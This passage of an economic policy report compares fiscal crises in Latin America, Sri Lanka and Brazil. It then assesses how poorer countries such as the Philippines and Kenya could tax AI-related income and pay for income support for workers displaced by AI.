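Martinelli and Vega (2018), in *Experimentos Radicales de Política, Inflación y Estabilización*, argue that Peru had relied on inflation to help fund its government since the 1970s. In their account, inflation became hyperinflation when the government could no longer borrow, and price controls and loose credit made matters worse. García's refusal to pay foreign lenders therefore saved dollars at first but left printing money as almost the only way to cover the deficit. Pastor and Wise, in *Peruvian Economic Policy in the 1980s*, see a wider Latin American problem in which governments swung between IMF-style austerity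 and heavy intervention and could not follow through on either.

### Is "macroeconomic populism" a good explanation?

In *Macroeconomic populism* (1990), Dornbusch and Edwards saw a common pattern in Chile and Peru, even though the two governments had very different political goals. In Edwards's later version, voters tired of stagnation and austerity elect a leader who denies that deficits are dangerous. Output and wages rise quickly while idle capacity and reserves last. Shortages, capital flight and high inflation follow. Eventually a new government cuts spending, usually with an IMF programme, and the poor are worse off than at the start.

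Edwards lists 15 such episodes in Latin America before 1990, and inflation was higher at the end of every one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dornbusch and Edwards define populism partly by policies that break budget constraints, so a government that redistributes income without a crisis may not be listed. Edwards leaves out Brazil's President Lula, for example, because Lula's policies were designed to avoid inflation and large imbalances. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, partly avoids this problem by selecting leaders for their rhetoric rather than their economic policies. It still finds that national income per person was about 10% lower after 15 years than it would otherwise have been. However, not all of these leaders funded transfers by creating money.

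Critics also ask why governments choose such policies. Sachs, in *Social Conflict and Populist Policies in Latin America*, points to conflict over how a country shares its income. Edwards' own list gives this some support, since eleven of the thirteen episodes that took place after the IMF began operating followed an IMF austerity programme. If AI put many people out of work and governments offered them nothing, voters might well turn to leaders who promised to ignore budget limits.

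Ecuador has used the US dollar since 2000, so its government could not create money to pay for expanded transfers. Under Rafael Correa, president from 2007 to 2017, inflation averaged 3.8% and inequality fell sharply. But the public deficit averaged 6% of GDP from 2013 to 2017, after years of high oil prices, and public debt rose from 17.6% of GDP in 2010 to 43.6% in 2017. Dollarisation protected the buying power of wages and benefits, but the government ended up with a debt problem.

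### Argentina, 2020–23

Argentina was already in crisis when the pandemic arrived. Inflation was 54% in 2019, private lenders had stopped lending, and the country owed the IMF $44 billion. Public debt was about 90% of GDP, more than three-quarters of it in foreign currency. The central bank reported almost $45 billion of reserves at the end of 2019, but excluding borrowed dollars, it had closer to $12 billion, enough to pay for about three months of goods imports.

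In 2020 Argentina's government made three payments of 10,000 pesos, worth about $150 each at the official rate, to about nine million informal workers and other people without a steady wage. These payments, called the Emergency Family Income, cost about 1% of GDP. The government also subsidised wages and energy bills while tax revenue fell, and the budget deficit reached about 8.5% of GDP. The central bank gave the government new money worth more than 7% of GDP that year. It took much of this money back by selling short-term bills to banks, then created more pesos to pay the interest on them.

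Argentina's inflation fell to 36% in 2020, when shops were shut and many prices frozen, but rose to 51% in 2021, 95% in 2022 and 211% in 2023. The official price of a dollar rose from about 60 pesos to more than 360, and people paid around 1,000 on the informal market. By December 2023 the central bank owed about $10 billion more than it had. Real wages fell, especially for informal workers, and the poverty rate rose from 35.5% in late 2019 to 41.7% in late 2023.

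The emergency payments cannot explain most of this inflation. They ended in 2020, and energy subsidies alone cost twice as much in a typical year. A drought in 2023 destroyed about $20 billion of farm exports. Prices had already risen 161% in the year to November 2023. In December the new president, Javier Milei, more than halved the official value of the peso, and prices rose by 25% that month. But the government had also used new money to cover deficits for four years, and people had little reason to hold pesos they expected to lose at least a third of their value every year.

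### Sri Lanka, 2019–22

Sri Lanka's deficit grew because of tax cuts, not transfers. In late 2019 Gotabaya Rajapaksa's new government cut value-added tax from 15% to 8% and exempted all but the largest firms. Tax revenue fell from almost 12% of GDP in 2019 to about 8% in 2020. The country had $7.6 billion of reserves, enough to cover four to five months of imports, but it had to pay foreign lenders more than $4 billion a year. Public debt was over 80% of GDP, and almost half of it was in foreign currency.

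During the pandemic, the government gave poor families 5,000 rupees (about $27) in each of two months. These payments cost little compared with the lost tax revenue. The deficit rose to more than 10% of GDP. Rating agencies downgraded the country, and it could no longer sell bonds abroad. The central bank bought government debt with new money, held the exchange rate near 200 rupees to the dollar and used its reserves to repay old bonds.

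Sri Lanka's reserves fell to $3.1 billion by the end of 2021. In March 2022 the central bank let the rupee fall, and a dollar soon cost about 360 rupees. In April the government stopped paying its foreign debts for the first time in the country's history. By May the country had less than $50 million in usable reserves, and people queued for days to buy fuel. Inflation peaked at 70% in September, when food cost almost twice as much as a year earlier, and wages did not keep up. The World Bank estimated that the poverty rate rose from 13% to 25% in 2022.

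Of the five countries, Sri Lanka suffered the loss most like the one AI could cause. Its earnings from tourism fell from $4.4 billion in 2018, the year before the Easter bombings, to $0.7 billion in 2020 and $0.5 billion in 2021, a loss of about 4% of GDP. Remittances rose in 2020 but then fell by almost half in two years, mainly because the central bank held the rupee too high, so migrants got a much better price for their dollars from informal dealers than from banks. Rajapaksa also banned chemical fertiliser in 2021 to save dollars and promote organic farming. Harvests fell, and the country had to import rice.

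### Brazil's emergency payments of 2020

Brazil began 2020 with $357 billion of foreign reserves, enough to pay for nearly two years of goods imports. Public debt was about 75% of GDP, high for an emerging economy. But around 95% of the federal government's debt was in reais, and Brazilian banks, pension funds and investment funds owned most of it.

From April, the government paid 600 reais a month, more than half the minimum wage, to informal workers, the unemployed and poor families. Single mothers received twice as much. The government halved the payments in September and ended them in December. The programme cost 293 billion reais, or 3.9% of GDP, and the public deficit rose to about 13% of GDP.

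The government paid for this mainly by selling bonds at home and using its cash balances. The central bank did not buy government bonds, although Congress had authorized it to. It did transfer to the government 325 billion reais of profit on its foreign reserves, which were worth more in reais after the currency fell. This was close to money creation, because the central bank still held the same dollars and the government now had more reais to spend.

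A dollar cost about 4 reais at the start of 2020 and 5.2 at the end, after reaching almost 6 in May. Yet Brazil's reserves hardly changed, and its current account deficit more than halved, because Brazilians imported less and stopped travelling abroad while China kept buying soya and iron ore. Inflation was 4.5%. The economy shrank by 3.3%, less than most forecasters had feared, and the official poverty rate fell from 25.9% to 24.1%.

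### Why did Brazil avoid a crisis?

| | Chile | Peru | Argentina | Sri Lanka | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the start, in months of imports | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4–5 | 23 |
| Largest deficit, share of GDP | 30% | over 10% | 8.5% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Main source of finance | New money | New money | New money | New money and domestic debt | Domestic debt |
| Years of large deficits | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
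| Inflation in the year before | 36% | 111% | 54% | 5% | 4% |
| Inflation in the worst year | 605% | over 7,000% | 211% | 57% | 10% |

Import figures are for goods, and Argentina's reserves exclude borrowed dollars. Sri Lanka's 57% is the rise in prices over the whole of 2022.

Large reserves helped Brazil mostly by reassuring people that the central bank would not run out of dollars, so they had no reason to rush to buy them. The governments of Chile and Peru also started with enough reserves to feel safe, but spent them within two or three years. Reserves give a government time, which Brazil used to end the programme.

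The currency of the debt made a larger difference. Sri Lanka's foreign-currency debt was worth about 45% of GDP when a dollar bought 200 rupees. When the dollar rose to 360 rupees, the same debt was worth about 81% of that earlier GDP. Brazil's government and central bank together held far more foreign currency than they owed, so the fall of the real gave them a paper gain. This also gave Brazilian investors a reason to keep buying government debt, since they knew that a weak real would not bankrupt the government.

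Brazil also scaled back its payments quickly. As they shrank and tax revenue recovered, the public deficit fell from about 13% of GDP in 2020 to a little over 4% in 2021. Investors did not have to consider how the government would fund payments of 3.9% of GDP every year. If it had borrowed to keep paying that much, and the interest rate had only matched the economy's growth rate, public debt would have risen by 39% of GDP in ten years.

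Global financial conditions are a weaker explanation. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to almost zero and offered dollars to several central banks, including Brazil's, and investors tolerated bond purchases by many emerging-market central banks. Cheap dollars helped countries that lenders already trusted, but Argentina and Sri Lanka faced the same low interest rates and still could not borrow abroad. Brazil would probably have found the same programme much harder in 2022, when US interest rates were rising fast.

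### What Brazil paid later

Brazil's inflation reached 10% in 2021 because of the weak real, expensive fuel, a drought that cut hydroelectric power, and probably the extra demand. Prices rose quickly almost everywhere that year, so the payments can explain only part of the inflation. The central bank raised its interest rate from 2% in March 2021 to 13.75% in August 2022. Interest on the public debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2020 to almost 6% in 2022. If even a quarter of that increase was due to the payments, they added about 0.5% of GDP to the yearly interest bill.

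Brazil stopped its emergency payments to poor people for the first three months of 2021, just as prices began to rise, then resumed them at a much lower rate for far fewer people. The poverty rate rose to 29.4% that year, above its pre-pandemic level. Politicians then could not go back to the old, small benefits. Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash programme for poor families, grew from about 0.4% of GDP in 2019 to about 1.5% in 2023, when it paid each family at least 600 reais. The emergency support left a lasting extra cost of about 1.1% of GDP a year, more than a quarter of what the emergency programme had cost.

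### How well do these cases fit AI?

Brazil's current account improved while the government was handing out money, because the pandemic reduced imports but didn't affect most exports. AI could have the opposite effect. If it replaced Filipino call-centre workers, exports would fall while the workers used income support to keep buying imported food and fuel. Losing half of outsourcing exports and a tenth of remittances would cost the Philippines about 4.9% of GDP a year, somewhat more than Sri Lanka lost when tourists stopped coming. The Philippines is much better protected than Sri Lanka was, with about $110 billion of reserves at the end of 2025. If its central bank tried to hold the peso steady with no new foreign finance, those reserves would cover a yearly loss of $24 billion for four and a half years at most. People would probably start buying dollars well before then, as in Krugman's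 model.

Tourists began returning to Sri Lanka in 2022, copper prices recovered in 1973, and Brazilian shops reopened. Lenders can reasonably cover a shortfall that they expect to be temporary. They have much less reason to do so if the work is permanently lost to AI, because each year of support adds to the country's debt without adding exports to repay it. A sudden stop might come before many people had lost their jobs, since investors can sell a country's bonds as soon as they expect its outsourcing exports to fall. Global conditions could also be worse than in 2020 if several outsourcing countries needed dollars at the same time.

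In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Allende's government took over hundreds of firms and farms, and production suffered. Pandemic rules closed restaurants and hairdressers, so cash could not put their staff back to work. Mass displacement by AI would leave farms, shops and building sites open, with more people available to work in them. Firms that used AI would also have higher profits to tax. AI would probably spread over several years, so a government could raise taxes and shift spending before its reserves ran low. None of the four governments that ended in crisis did this in time, and Sri Lanka's cut taxes instead.

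## Can taxes reach the income that AI moves to firms and owners abroad?

A government that cannot safely create money for income support has to tax or borrow. Taxing becomes harder when AI shifts income from local workers to AI suppliers and shareholders abroad, because tax offices can collect much more easily from people and firms at home.

### What happens to existing taxes

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing work, while poorer ones rely more on taxing what people buy. They do this mainly through value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect and consumers ultimately pay. The table uses averages from the OECD's revenue statistics.

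| Approximate share of tax revenue, 2022 | OECD (mostly rich countries) | Latin America and the Caribbean | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax, mostly on wages | 24% | 9% | 18% |
| Social security contributions | 25% | 17% | 7% |
| Tax on company profits | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Taxes on goods and services, including imports | 32% | 48% | 51% |

Import duties alone bring in about a tenth of tax revenue in Africa, compared with less than 1% in the OECD.

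Poorer countries' revenue may be less safe than these figures suggest. Most of their workers pay little or no income tax, and many do physical work that AI cannot yet do, but people who lose their incomes also buy less, so consumption taxes fall too. A Filipino call-centre agent who earns 360,000 pesos a year pays about 16,500 pesos in income tax, because the first 250,000 is exempt. If she spends 200,000 pesos on things that carry the country's 12% VAT, the government gets another 21,400 pesos, which is more than it collects from her wage.

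The workers who pay income tax tend to have the office jobs that AI threatens most. Only about 2% of Indians pay it, yet it brings in more than a quarter of the central government's tax revenue. Since April 2025, most people who earn less than 1.2 million rupees a year have owed no income tax, so the revenue now depends even more on well-paid staff such as programmers and bank managers.

How much revenue a country loses depends on where the replaced wages go. Suppose the country in cases A and B taxes wages at 15%, profits at 25% and all spending at 10%, and that nobody abroad will lend to it. In case A, where local firms buy the AI, the government loses $0.75 billion of tax on the replaced wages but gains almost $0.9 billion from the firms' new profits. Spending taxes fall by $0.5 billion as income drops from $100 billion to $95 billion, so the overall loss is about $0.4 billion. In case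 B, where foreign clients buy the AI, there is no new profit to tax and income drops to $83.3 billion. The government loses $2.4 billion, more than two-thirds of it from spending taxes. Both losses would be larger if they included the income tax no longer collected from shopkeepers and builders who lose customers.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of output if public services grow with demand. If governments hold services at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. Foreign ownership can reverse that improvement, because governments can't collect consumption tax on income that owners spend abroad, or profit tax on it if only the owner's home country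 can tax it. The model leaves out unemployment and any extra benefits for displaced workers.

The gap between wage and profit taxes matters less in many poorer countries, where firms that declare their profits often pay 25–30% and most workers pay no tax on their wages. The income that goes abroad is probably a bigger worry for these countries.

### Wossnig's simulation

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes that might reach the income AI moves to firms and owners abroad. It simulates 2,000 households, firms, a government and the rest of the world. Firms combine routine workers with robots, and office workers with AI. A foreign company owns the AI models and charges well above the cost of running them. Wossnig sets this excess, or rent, at a quarter of the value that office workers and AI produce together. The rent comes to about 13% of national output and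 leaves the country every year as a licence fee.

| Taxes in the simulation | Revenue from firms and AI, share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0% | 69% |
| With a 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| With a 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| With a 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
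| With the robot and AI revenue taxes together | 5.2% | 48% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because firms deduct the licence fee for the AI model as a cost, and competition eventually removes their other profits. A robot tax falls on machines but not on the rent from the model, and taxing computing does not help much either. The location of data centres does not affect long-run tax revenue, because the rent goes to whoever owns the model.

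Several Americans, including the investor Mark Cuban, have proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure AI use. Wossnig thinks this is the wrong tax base because suppliers can change how they count tokens, and because prices per token have fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be either ruinously high or too small to matter. The simulation does not model tokens, so it does not test either objection.

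The AI revenue tax also reaches much more than the rent. To raise 3.7% of output at a 10% rate, it must apply to 37% of output, almost three times the rent, so most of the tax falls on the ordinary cost of providing AI. When Wossnig lets the supplier respond to taxes by offering less AI, long-run output drops to about four-fifths of its untaxed level. The supplier can also record the fee in a low-tax country. In a version with heavier taxes, recording it there cuts revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

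The size of the rent is an assumption. Wossnig thinks it could rise to a quarter of output or more, but the leading AI companies were still losing money in June 2026. Competition, for example from open-weight models, could also eliminate the rent, and Wossnig points out that the government would then have nothing to tax. That could still be better for a country short of dollars, because it would not need foreign currency to pay the fee, while a tax would recover only part of the fee.

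A more serious limitation for countries such as Kenya is that Wossnig built the simulation for the United Kingdom, which issues a reserve currency, and left out the exchange rate. In the main version, the foreign owner spends all of its rent on British assets, so the money returns to Britain. An American company may be willing to hold pounds, but it is unlikely to want billions of Kenyan shillings, so Kenya would have to find dollars. Wossnig also tries a version in which the owner takes the rent home as goods. Foreign ownership then disappears, but output is at least a quarter lower than in the main version. Kenya's position would probably be closer to this second version.

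The simulation also keeps output at full capacity, so displaced workers' lost spending never causes a slump. It ignores tax treaties, many of which would forbid a 30% tax on the fee. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts, since it stays the same whether the rent is 10% or 40% of the value that office workers and AI produce. But the ranking assumes that the supplier bears the tax, and in practice the supplier may pass it on by charging more.

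### What four taxes could raise in the Philippines

The table uses the earlier estimates that Filipinos pay OpenAI up to $583 million a year, including $350 million for consumer subscriptions. The last column is a hypothetical in which AI use reaches the scale of case A, with AI fees at 1.5% of GDP and local firms' extra profits at 3.5% of GDP.

| | On today's payments to OpenAI | On the scale of case A |
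|---|---|---|
| 12% VAT on imported AI | $42 million | $220 million |
| 3% digital services tax | $17 million | $220 million |
| 15% withholding tax on AI fees | $87 million | $1.1 billion |
| 25% tax on local firms' extra profits | – | $4.3 billion |

The larger VAT figure assumes that a quarter of AI fees come from buyers who cannot reclaim the tax. None of the figures accounts for people using less AI because of the tax. At the scale of case A, lost wages would be about $25 billion a year, so all four taxes together would replace less than a quarter of them.

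None of the four taxes would reach the money in case B, which stays abroad with the client and its AI supplier.

### Value-added tax

The Philippines has charged its 12% VAT on foreign digital services since June 2025. When the law passed, the government expected the tax to raise about 105 billion pesos over five years from all such services, including films and music. That is roughly $360 million a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP.

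Consumers pay most of this tax through higher prices. Firms that charge VAT on their own sales can reclaim what they pay on AI, so most business use raises no net revenue. Banks are an important exception because they generally charge no VAT on loans and so cannot reclaim it on their purchases. A bank that replaces clerks with imported AI starts paying 12% VAT on work that carried none when people did it, which gives it a small reason to keep the clerks.

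VAT saves foreign currency only if people buy less or the supplier lowers its price. If the tax reduced Filipinos' AI subscriptions by 6%, the country would save $21 million a year. Raising the VAT rate on everything would bring in far more pesos, but it would only move money between residents, so it would save foreign currency only if the recipients spent less of that money on imports than the taxpayers would have.

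The main advantage of VAT is legal. It treats local and foreign suppliers alike, and tax treaties on income do not prevent it.

### Withholding tax

Under a withholding tax, the local buyer sends part of the foreign supplier's fee to the government. Suppose a bank in Manila owes a foreign AI company $1 million and the tax is 15%. If the price stays the same, the company receives $850,000 and the government gets pesos worth $150,000. The country spends $150,000 less in foreign currency, so the company has in effect paid the tax.

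Many contracts prevent this with a "gross-up" clause, which makes the buyer pay enough extra for the supplier to receive the full amount. The bank's bill then rises to $1,176,000. The government gets pesos worth $176,000, all of it from the bank, and $1 million still goes abroad. The tax therefore saves no foreign currency unless the bank uses less AI.

In case A, a 15% withholding tax would save $225 million a year if suppliers paid it. With an import propensity of 0.3, this would raise the country's sustainable income from $95 billion to $95.75 billion. If local firms paid the tax instead, sustainable income would stay at $95 billion.

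A supplier with strong competitors in the country may have to accept a lower price after tax, but one that charges the same dollar price everywhere will probably add the tax to its customers' bills.

A third possibility is that the supplier's home government pays, by giving the company a credit for the foreign tax against its tax bill at home. This is the best outcome for the importing country, because it saves foreign currency and the supplier has no reason to raise its price. But most major service-exporting countries do not give this credit for remote services unless a treaty requires it, according to ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*. The credit is also worth little to an AI company that makes a loss and owes no tax at home.

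The tax can be very heavy because it is charged on sales, with no deduction for costs. A supplier that keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales would lose three-quarters of that profit to a 15% withholding tax. In a commentary for Bloomberg Tax, a partner at the law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that such taxes would hold back growth in both countries.

A withholding tax is easiest to collect when the buyer is a company. An individual who pays for ChatGPT by card will not withhold tax, though the card issuer could. If a service is free and users provide data in exchange, there is no payment to withhold from, as Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Cross Border Services fifth session* (2026) points out.

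### Digital services taxes

A company pays a digital services tax directly, usually at 2–3% of its revenue from local users. India's version, the equalisation levy, began in 2016 with a 6% tax on online advertising. In 2020 India added a 2% tax on foreign companies' other online sales. At their peak the two taxes raised roughly 40 billion rupees a year (about half a billion dollars), or around 0.02% of GDP.

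These taxes save foreign currency only to the extent that suppliers accept a lower income, and suppliers often pass the tax on to customers instead. After Britain introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisers' bills there. AI suppliers could easily do the same.

### Taxing local firms' gains

The government already has the power to tax what local firms gain from AI, and no treaty prevents this. In case A, that gain is more than twice the AI fees.

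Shareholders bear most of this tax. It saves the most foreign currency when they are foreigners who would have taken the profit home. Taxing local shareholders saves foreign currency only if they would have spent more of the money abroad than the recipients of support do.

The Philippines gives up much of this revenue. Approved outsourcing firms can pay 5% of their gross income instead of the usual 25% of profits, often after several years without any income tax. The call centre in the earlier example made $21 million more profit when it replaced half its workers with AI. The government would collect about $1 million of that at the special rate and $5.3 million at the normal one. If the whole industry replaced half its workers with AI, the difference in revenue would be about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP.

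Some firms would leave if the Philippines ended these tax breaks. The global minimum tax that over 130 countries agreed to in 2021 reduces this risk for the largest multinationals. It lets a host country raise these firms' tax to 15%, and if the country charges less, another government may collect the difference.

Foreign owners can also move profit abroad before the host country taxes it. An American parent company could buy AI for all its subsidiaries and charge the one in Manila far more than its share of the cost. The subsidiary would then deduct that fee from its taxable profit in the Philippines. Tax offices can challenge such prices, but there is little evidence yet of what a fair price for AI within a company would be. A withholding tax on these fees helps by collecting some revenue even if a challenge fails.

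Wossnig's finding that corporate tax raises almost nothing applies to an economy where competition has already removed firms' profits. While AI is still spreading, early adopters may earn large profits, so a government does better to tax those profits early, before price cuts or more expensive AI eliminate them.

### What tax treaties allow

International tax rules still follow model treaties that the League of Nations drew up in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same income. Under most treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or other fixed place of business there. An AI supplier can serve millions of customers without one. RegFollower reports that participants in the UN negotiations named treaties as the most important obstacle to taxing services from abroad.

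ICTD calculates that tax treaties cover 76% of the services imported by lower-middle-income countries and 11% of those imported by low-income countries. The average lower-middle-income country has 35% covered, so the 76% figure mostly reflects a few large importers. India and the Philippines have treaties with the United States that would probably stop them from taxing an ordinary AI subscription as income. Kenya has no such treaty. Since the end of 2024, it has treated 10% of a foreign digital company's local revenue as profit and taxed that at 30%, which comes to 3% of revenue.

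### American trade threats

Digital services taxes avoid many treaty limits because they apply to revenue instead of income. The US government regards them as discrimination against American companies. Between 2019 and 2021, it investigated several countries' taxes and approved 25% tariffs on some of those countries' goods, but then suspended the tariffs. President Trump ordered new investigations in February 2025.

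Canada dropped its tax that June, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks. India had ended its 2% levy in August 2024, and it ended its 6% levy in April 2025 while trying to avoid higher American tariffs. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements in which they promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

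Governments give in because even a small loss of exports can outweigh the revenue from the tax. The Philippines sells about $14 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 3% tax on its payments to OpenAI would raise $17 million, but if American tariffs cut its exports to the United States by only 1%, the country would lose $140 million of foreign currency. If payments to OpenAI reached the scale of case A, the tax would raise $220 million, still less than 2% of the value of those exports.

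Wossnig argues that accepting retaliation makes more sense as AI rents grow. That may be true for Britain, but a country short of dollars has to compare the export earnings it would lose with the foreign currency the tax would save. The tax saves almost no foreign currency if suppliers pass it on to local customers.

### The UN tax negotiations

Developing countries have tried to change the treaty rules through the United Nations. Since 2025 a UN committee has been negotiating a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The sixth of nine planned sessions opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. After three more sessions in 2027, the texts should reach the General Assembly in September 2027. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) gives the full timetable.

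The draft services protocol of July 2026 would let a country tax automated digital services whose users are in the country, even if the supplier has no office there. The draft defines these as services that need little human involvement. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) lists cloud computing among them, and the definition seems to fit AI models as well. The draft also covers digital services taxes. The Committee on Fiscal Studies (2026) at the University of Nairobi had argued that excluding these taxes would expose them to challenges under existing treaties. But because the draft covers them, its maximum rates, which are still blank, would also apply to them.

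Suppliers could choose to pay tax on their profits instead of their revenue. The draft says only that a country should receive a "reasonable allocation" of the profits. The UN's model treaty has a clearer formula for digital services:

taxable profit = 30% × local revenue × the company's profit margin.

A supplier with $100 million of local revenue and a 20% margin would have $6 million of taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, it would pay $1.5 million, or 1.5% of its revenue. A company that made a loss would pay nothing under this formula, and probably under the draft too. ICTD adds that a multinational could avoid the tax by leaving little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service.

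The hardest question is what happens to existing treaties. Because treaties cover more than 80% of trade in services, a protocol that applied only where no treaty exists would change little. The July draft of the convention would require a country to negotiate in good faith if a treaty partner asked for changes, but it could not make the two countries agree. At the August session in New York, some governments supported a duty to renegotiate, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes that session as a procedural gain but not a breakthrough on who may tax what. A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* finds several of the most important questions still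 open.

More than 100 campaign groups and trade unions worry that the protocols could tie poorer countries more closely to the present system. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) explains that both drafts rely on existing treaties and on current rules for pricing trade within multinationals. The groups want clauses that leave countries free to make bigger reforms later.

Negotiators in Nairobi have also disagreed about low-tax countries, where an AI company might record its fees. Zambia, speaking for the African countries, proposed that governments "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices instead of only exploring them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed this, according to the Tax Justice Network's daily reports from the talks (*UN tax convention*, 2025).

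The biggest gap for AI fees is that the United States has left the negotiations. The protocol would apply to companies based in countries that join it, and most of the leading AI suppliers are American. It could still cover a supplier that bills customers through a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore, if those countries signed. But the supplier could switch to billing from the United States, where the protocol would not apply and the US government would have no duty to credit the tax.

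## What would income support cost, and who would it reach?

Taxes on AI and its profits would replace only part of the lost wages, so a government has to decide whom to pay, how much, and how to get the money to them. Most poorer countries have pensions for people with formal jobs and small cash payments for some of the poor, but almost nothing for an office worker who has just lost their job.

### What governments spend now

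Social protection has three parts. Workers pay into social insurance, which is mostly pensions. Social assistance gives people cash, food or other help whether or not they have paid in. Labour market programmes include training and unemployment benefits. The table shows averages from *Mind the Gap* (Tesliuc and Martinez Cordova, 2025), which combines household surveys with government spending data. The high-income countries are ones that the World Bank works with or used to work with, such as Chile and Bulgaria.

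| | Low-income | Lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive any benefit | 25% | 42% | 61% | 82% |
| People who receive social insurance | 2% | 8% | 26% | 41% |
| Total spending, share of GDP | 1.6% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Social assistance, share of GDP | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Labour market programmes, share of GDP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

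Social assistance benefits for poor people are small, making up only 11% of what recipients earn or consume, according to *Wake-Up Call for Social Assistance?* (Okamura, Iyengar and Andrews, 2025). Spending on social assistance has stayed at about 1.5% of GDP since 2010, while the share of people it reaches has risen by nine percentage points to 42%.

### The cost of closing basic gaps

Even without AI, most countries are far from giving everyone basic protection. Cattaneo, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024), in *Financing gap for universal social protection*, estimate the missing money for 133 low- and middle-income countries. For each group, such as old people, the calculation is roughly

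gap = number of people × yearly benefit × share not yet covered.

Old people and people with severe disabilities would get a benefit equal to the national poverty line all year. Children would get a quarter of that amount, while new mothers would get the full amount for four months and unemployed people for 26 weeks. Administration adds 5% to the cost. In a country with a million old people, 40% of whom have pensions, and a poverty line of $600 a year, the pension gap is $378 million, including administration.

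For lower-middle-income countries, these cash benefits would cost an extra 2.3% of GDP a year, and basic health care another 4.6%. For both together, upper-middle-income countries would need 1.4% and low-income countries 52.3%, which no government could raise from its own economy. Extreme cases push the low-income average up, including Sudan, where war has wrecked the economy. The region's largest estimated gap is 380% of GDP.

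Governments could expand coverage more slowly. The ILO's *Closing the financing gap for universal social protection* (2024) proposes covering another 2% of people each year, which would cost lower-middle-income countries 0.07% of GDP in the first year and about 0.7% in the tenth.

In the estimate for lower-middle-income countries, unemployment benefits cost only 0.2% of GDP. That would pay people who are unemployed today a poverty-line benefit for half a year. Mass displacement would add many more claimants, most of them used to living on much more than the poverty line.

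### Three schemes for Kenya

The Philippines no longer serves as a lower-middle-income example because the World Bank moved it to the upper-middle-income group in July 2026 (Ang, 2026, *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status*). Its national income per person had reached $4,850, according to Viet Nam News, just above the threshold of $4,636.

Kenya is still in the lower group. Its GDP was about 17.5 trillion shillings in 2025, or $135 billion at 130 shillings to the dollar. The government collects roughly 3 trillion shillings a year and spends about a third of that on interest. Its main cash programme, Inua Jamii, costs around 0.2% of GDP and pays 2,000 shillings a month to well over a million old people, people with severe disabilities and families caring for orphans.

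Suppose that 500,000 of Kenya's roughly 3.2 million formal employees lose their jobs to AI in one year, and that they earned 75,000 shillings a month on average. Under one scheme, the government pays them half of that for six months. A second scheme gives 1,000 shillings a month to each of the 18 million people in the poorest third of the population. A third scheme gives the same amount to all 54 million Kenyans.

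Nobody publishes the share of each group's spending that goes on imports. Kenya's imports are worth about a fifth of GDP, so the table uses an assumed share of 20% for the whole population. The assumed share is 15% for the poorest third, who spend more of their money on local food, and 30% for formal workers.

| | Unemployment benefit | Cash for the poorest third | Universal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
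| People paid | 500,000 | 18 million | 54 million |
| Shillings each per month | 37,500, for six months | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost in a year, shillings | 113 billion | 216 billion | 648 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Share of government revenue | 4% | 7% | 22% |
| Recipients' spending on imports | $0.26 billion | $0.25 billion | $1 billion |

The unemployment benefit is cheap mainly because it ends after six months. If nobody found work and the government kept paying, it would cost 225 billion shillings a year, slightly more than the scheme for the poorest third. The treasury would also lose the income tax these workers used to pay, about 12,500 shillings a month each at 2025 rates. That comes to 75 billion a year, two-thirds of the cost of the six-month benefit.

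The universal payment would use about 70% of the foreign currency that Kenya earns from tea exports. The import figures cover only what recipients buy. If the government borrowed or created the money, shopkeepers and farmers would spend their extra income too, and imports would rise further.

Taxing better-off Kenyans would reduce imports instead. If the taxpayers would have spent 30% of the money on imports, cash for the poorest third would reduce the country's import bill by $250 million a year, and the universal payment would reduce it by $500 million. But the unemployment benefit would leave the bill unchanged, because it moves money between people who spend similar shares of their money on imports.

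But such taxes can be politically impossible. In June 2024, after deadly protests, President William Ruto withdrew a tax bill meant to raise 346 billion shillings. The universal payment would need almost twice as much.

### Who loses work, and who is on the lists?

The universal payment would give a laid-off formal worker with three dependants 4,000 shillings a month for the whole family, or about 5% of the lost salary. The scheme for the poorest third would pay the family nothing unless it became poor and an official identified it as poor. Kenya has no unemployment insurance, but employers must pay dismissed staff at least 15 days' wages for each year of service. A bank worker dismissed after six years would get about three months' pay.

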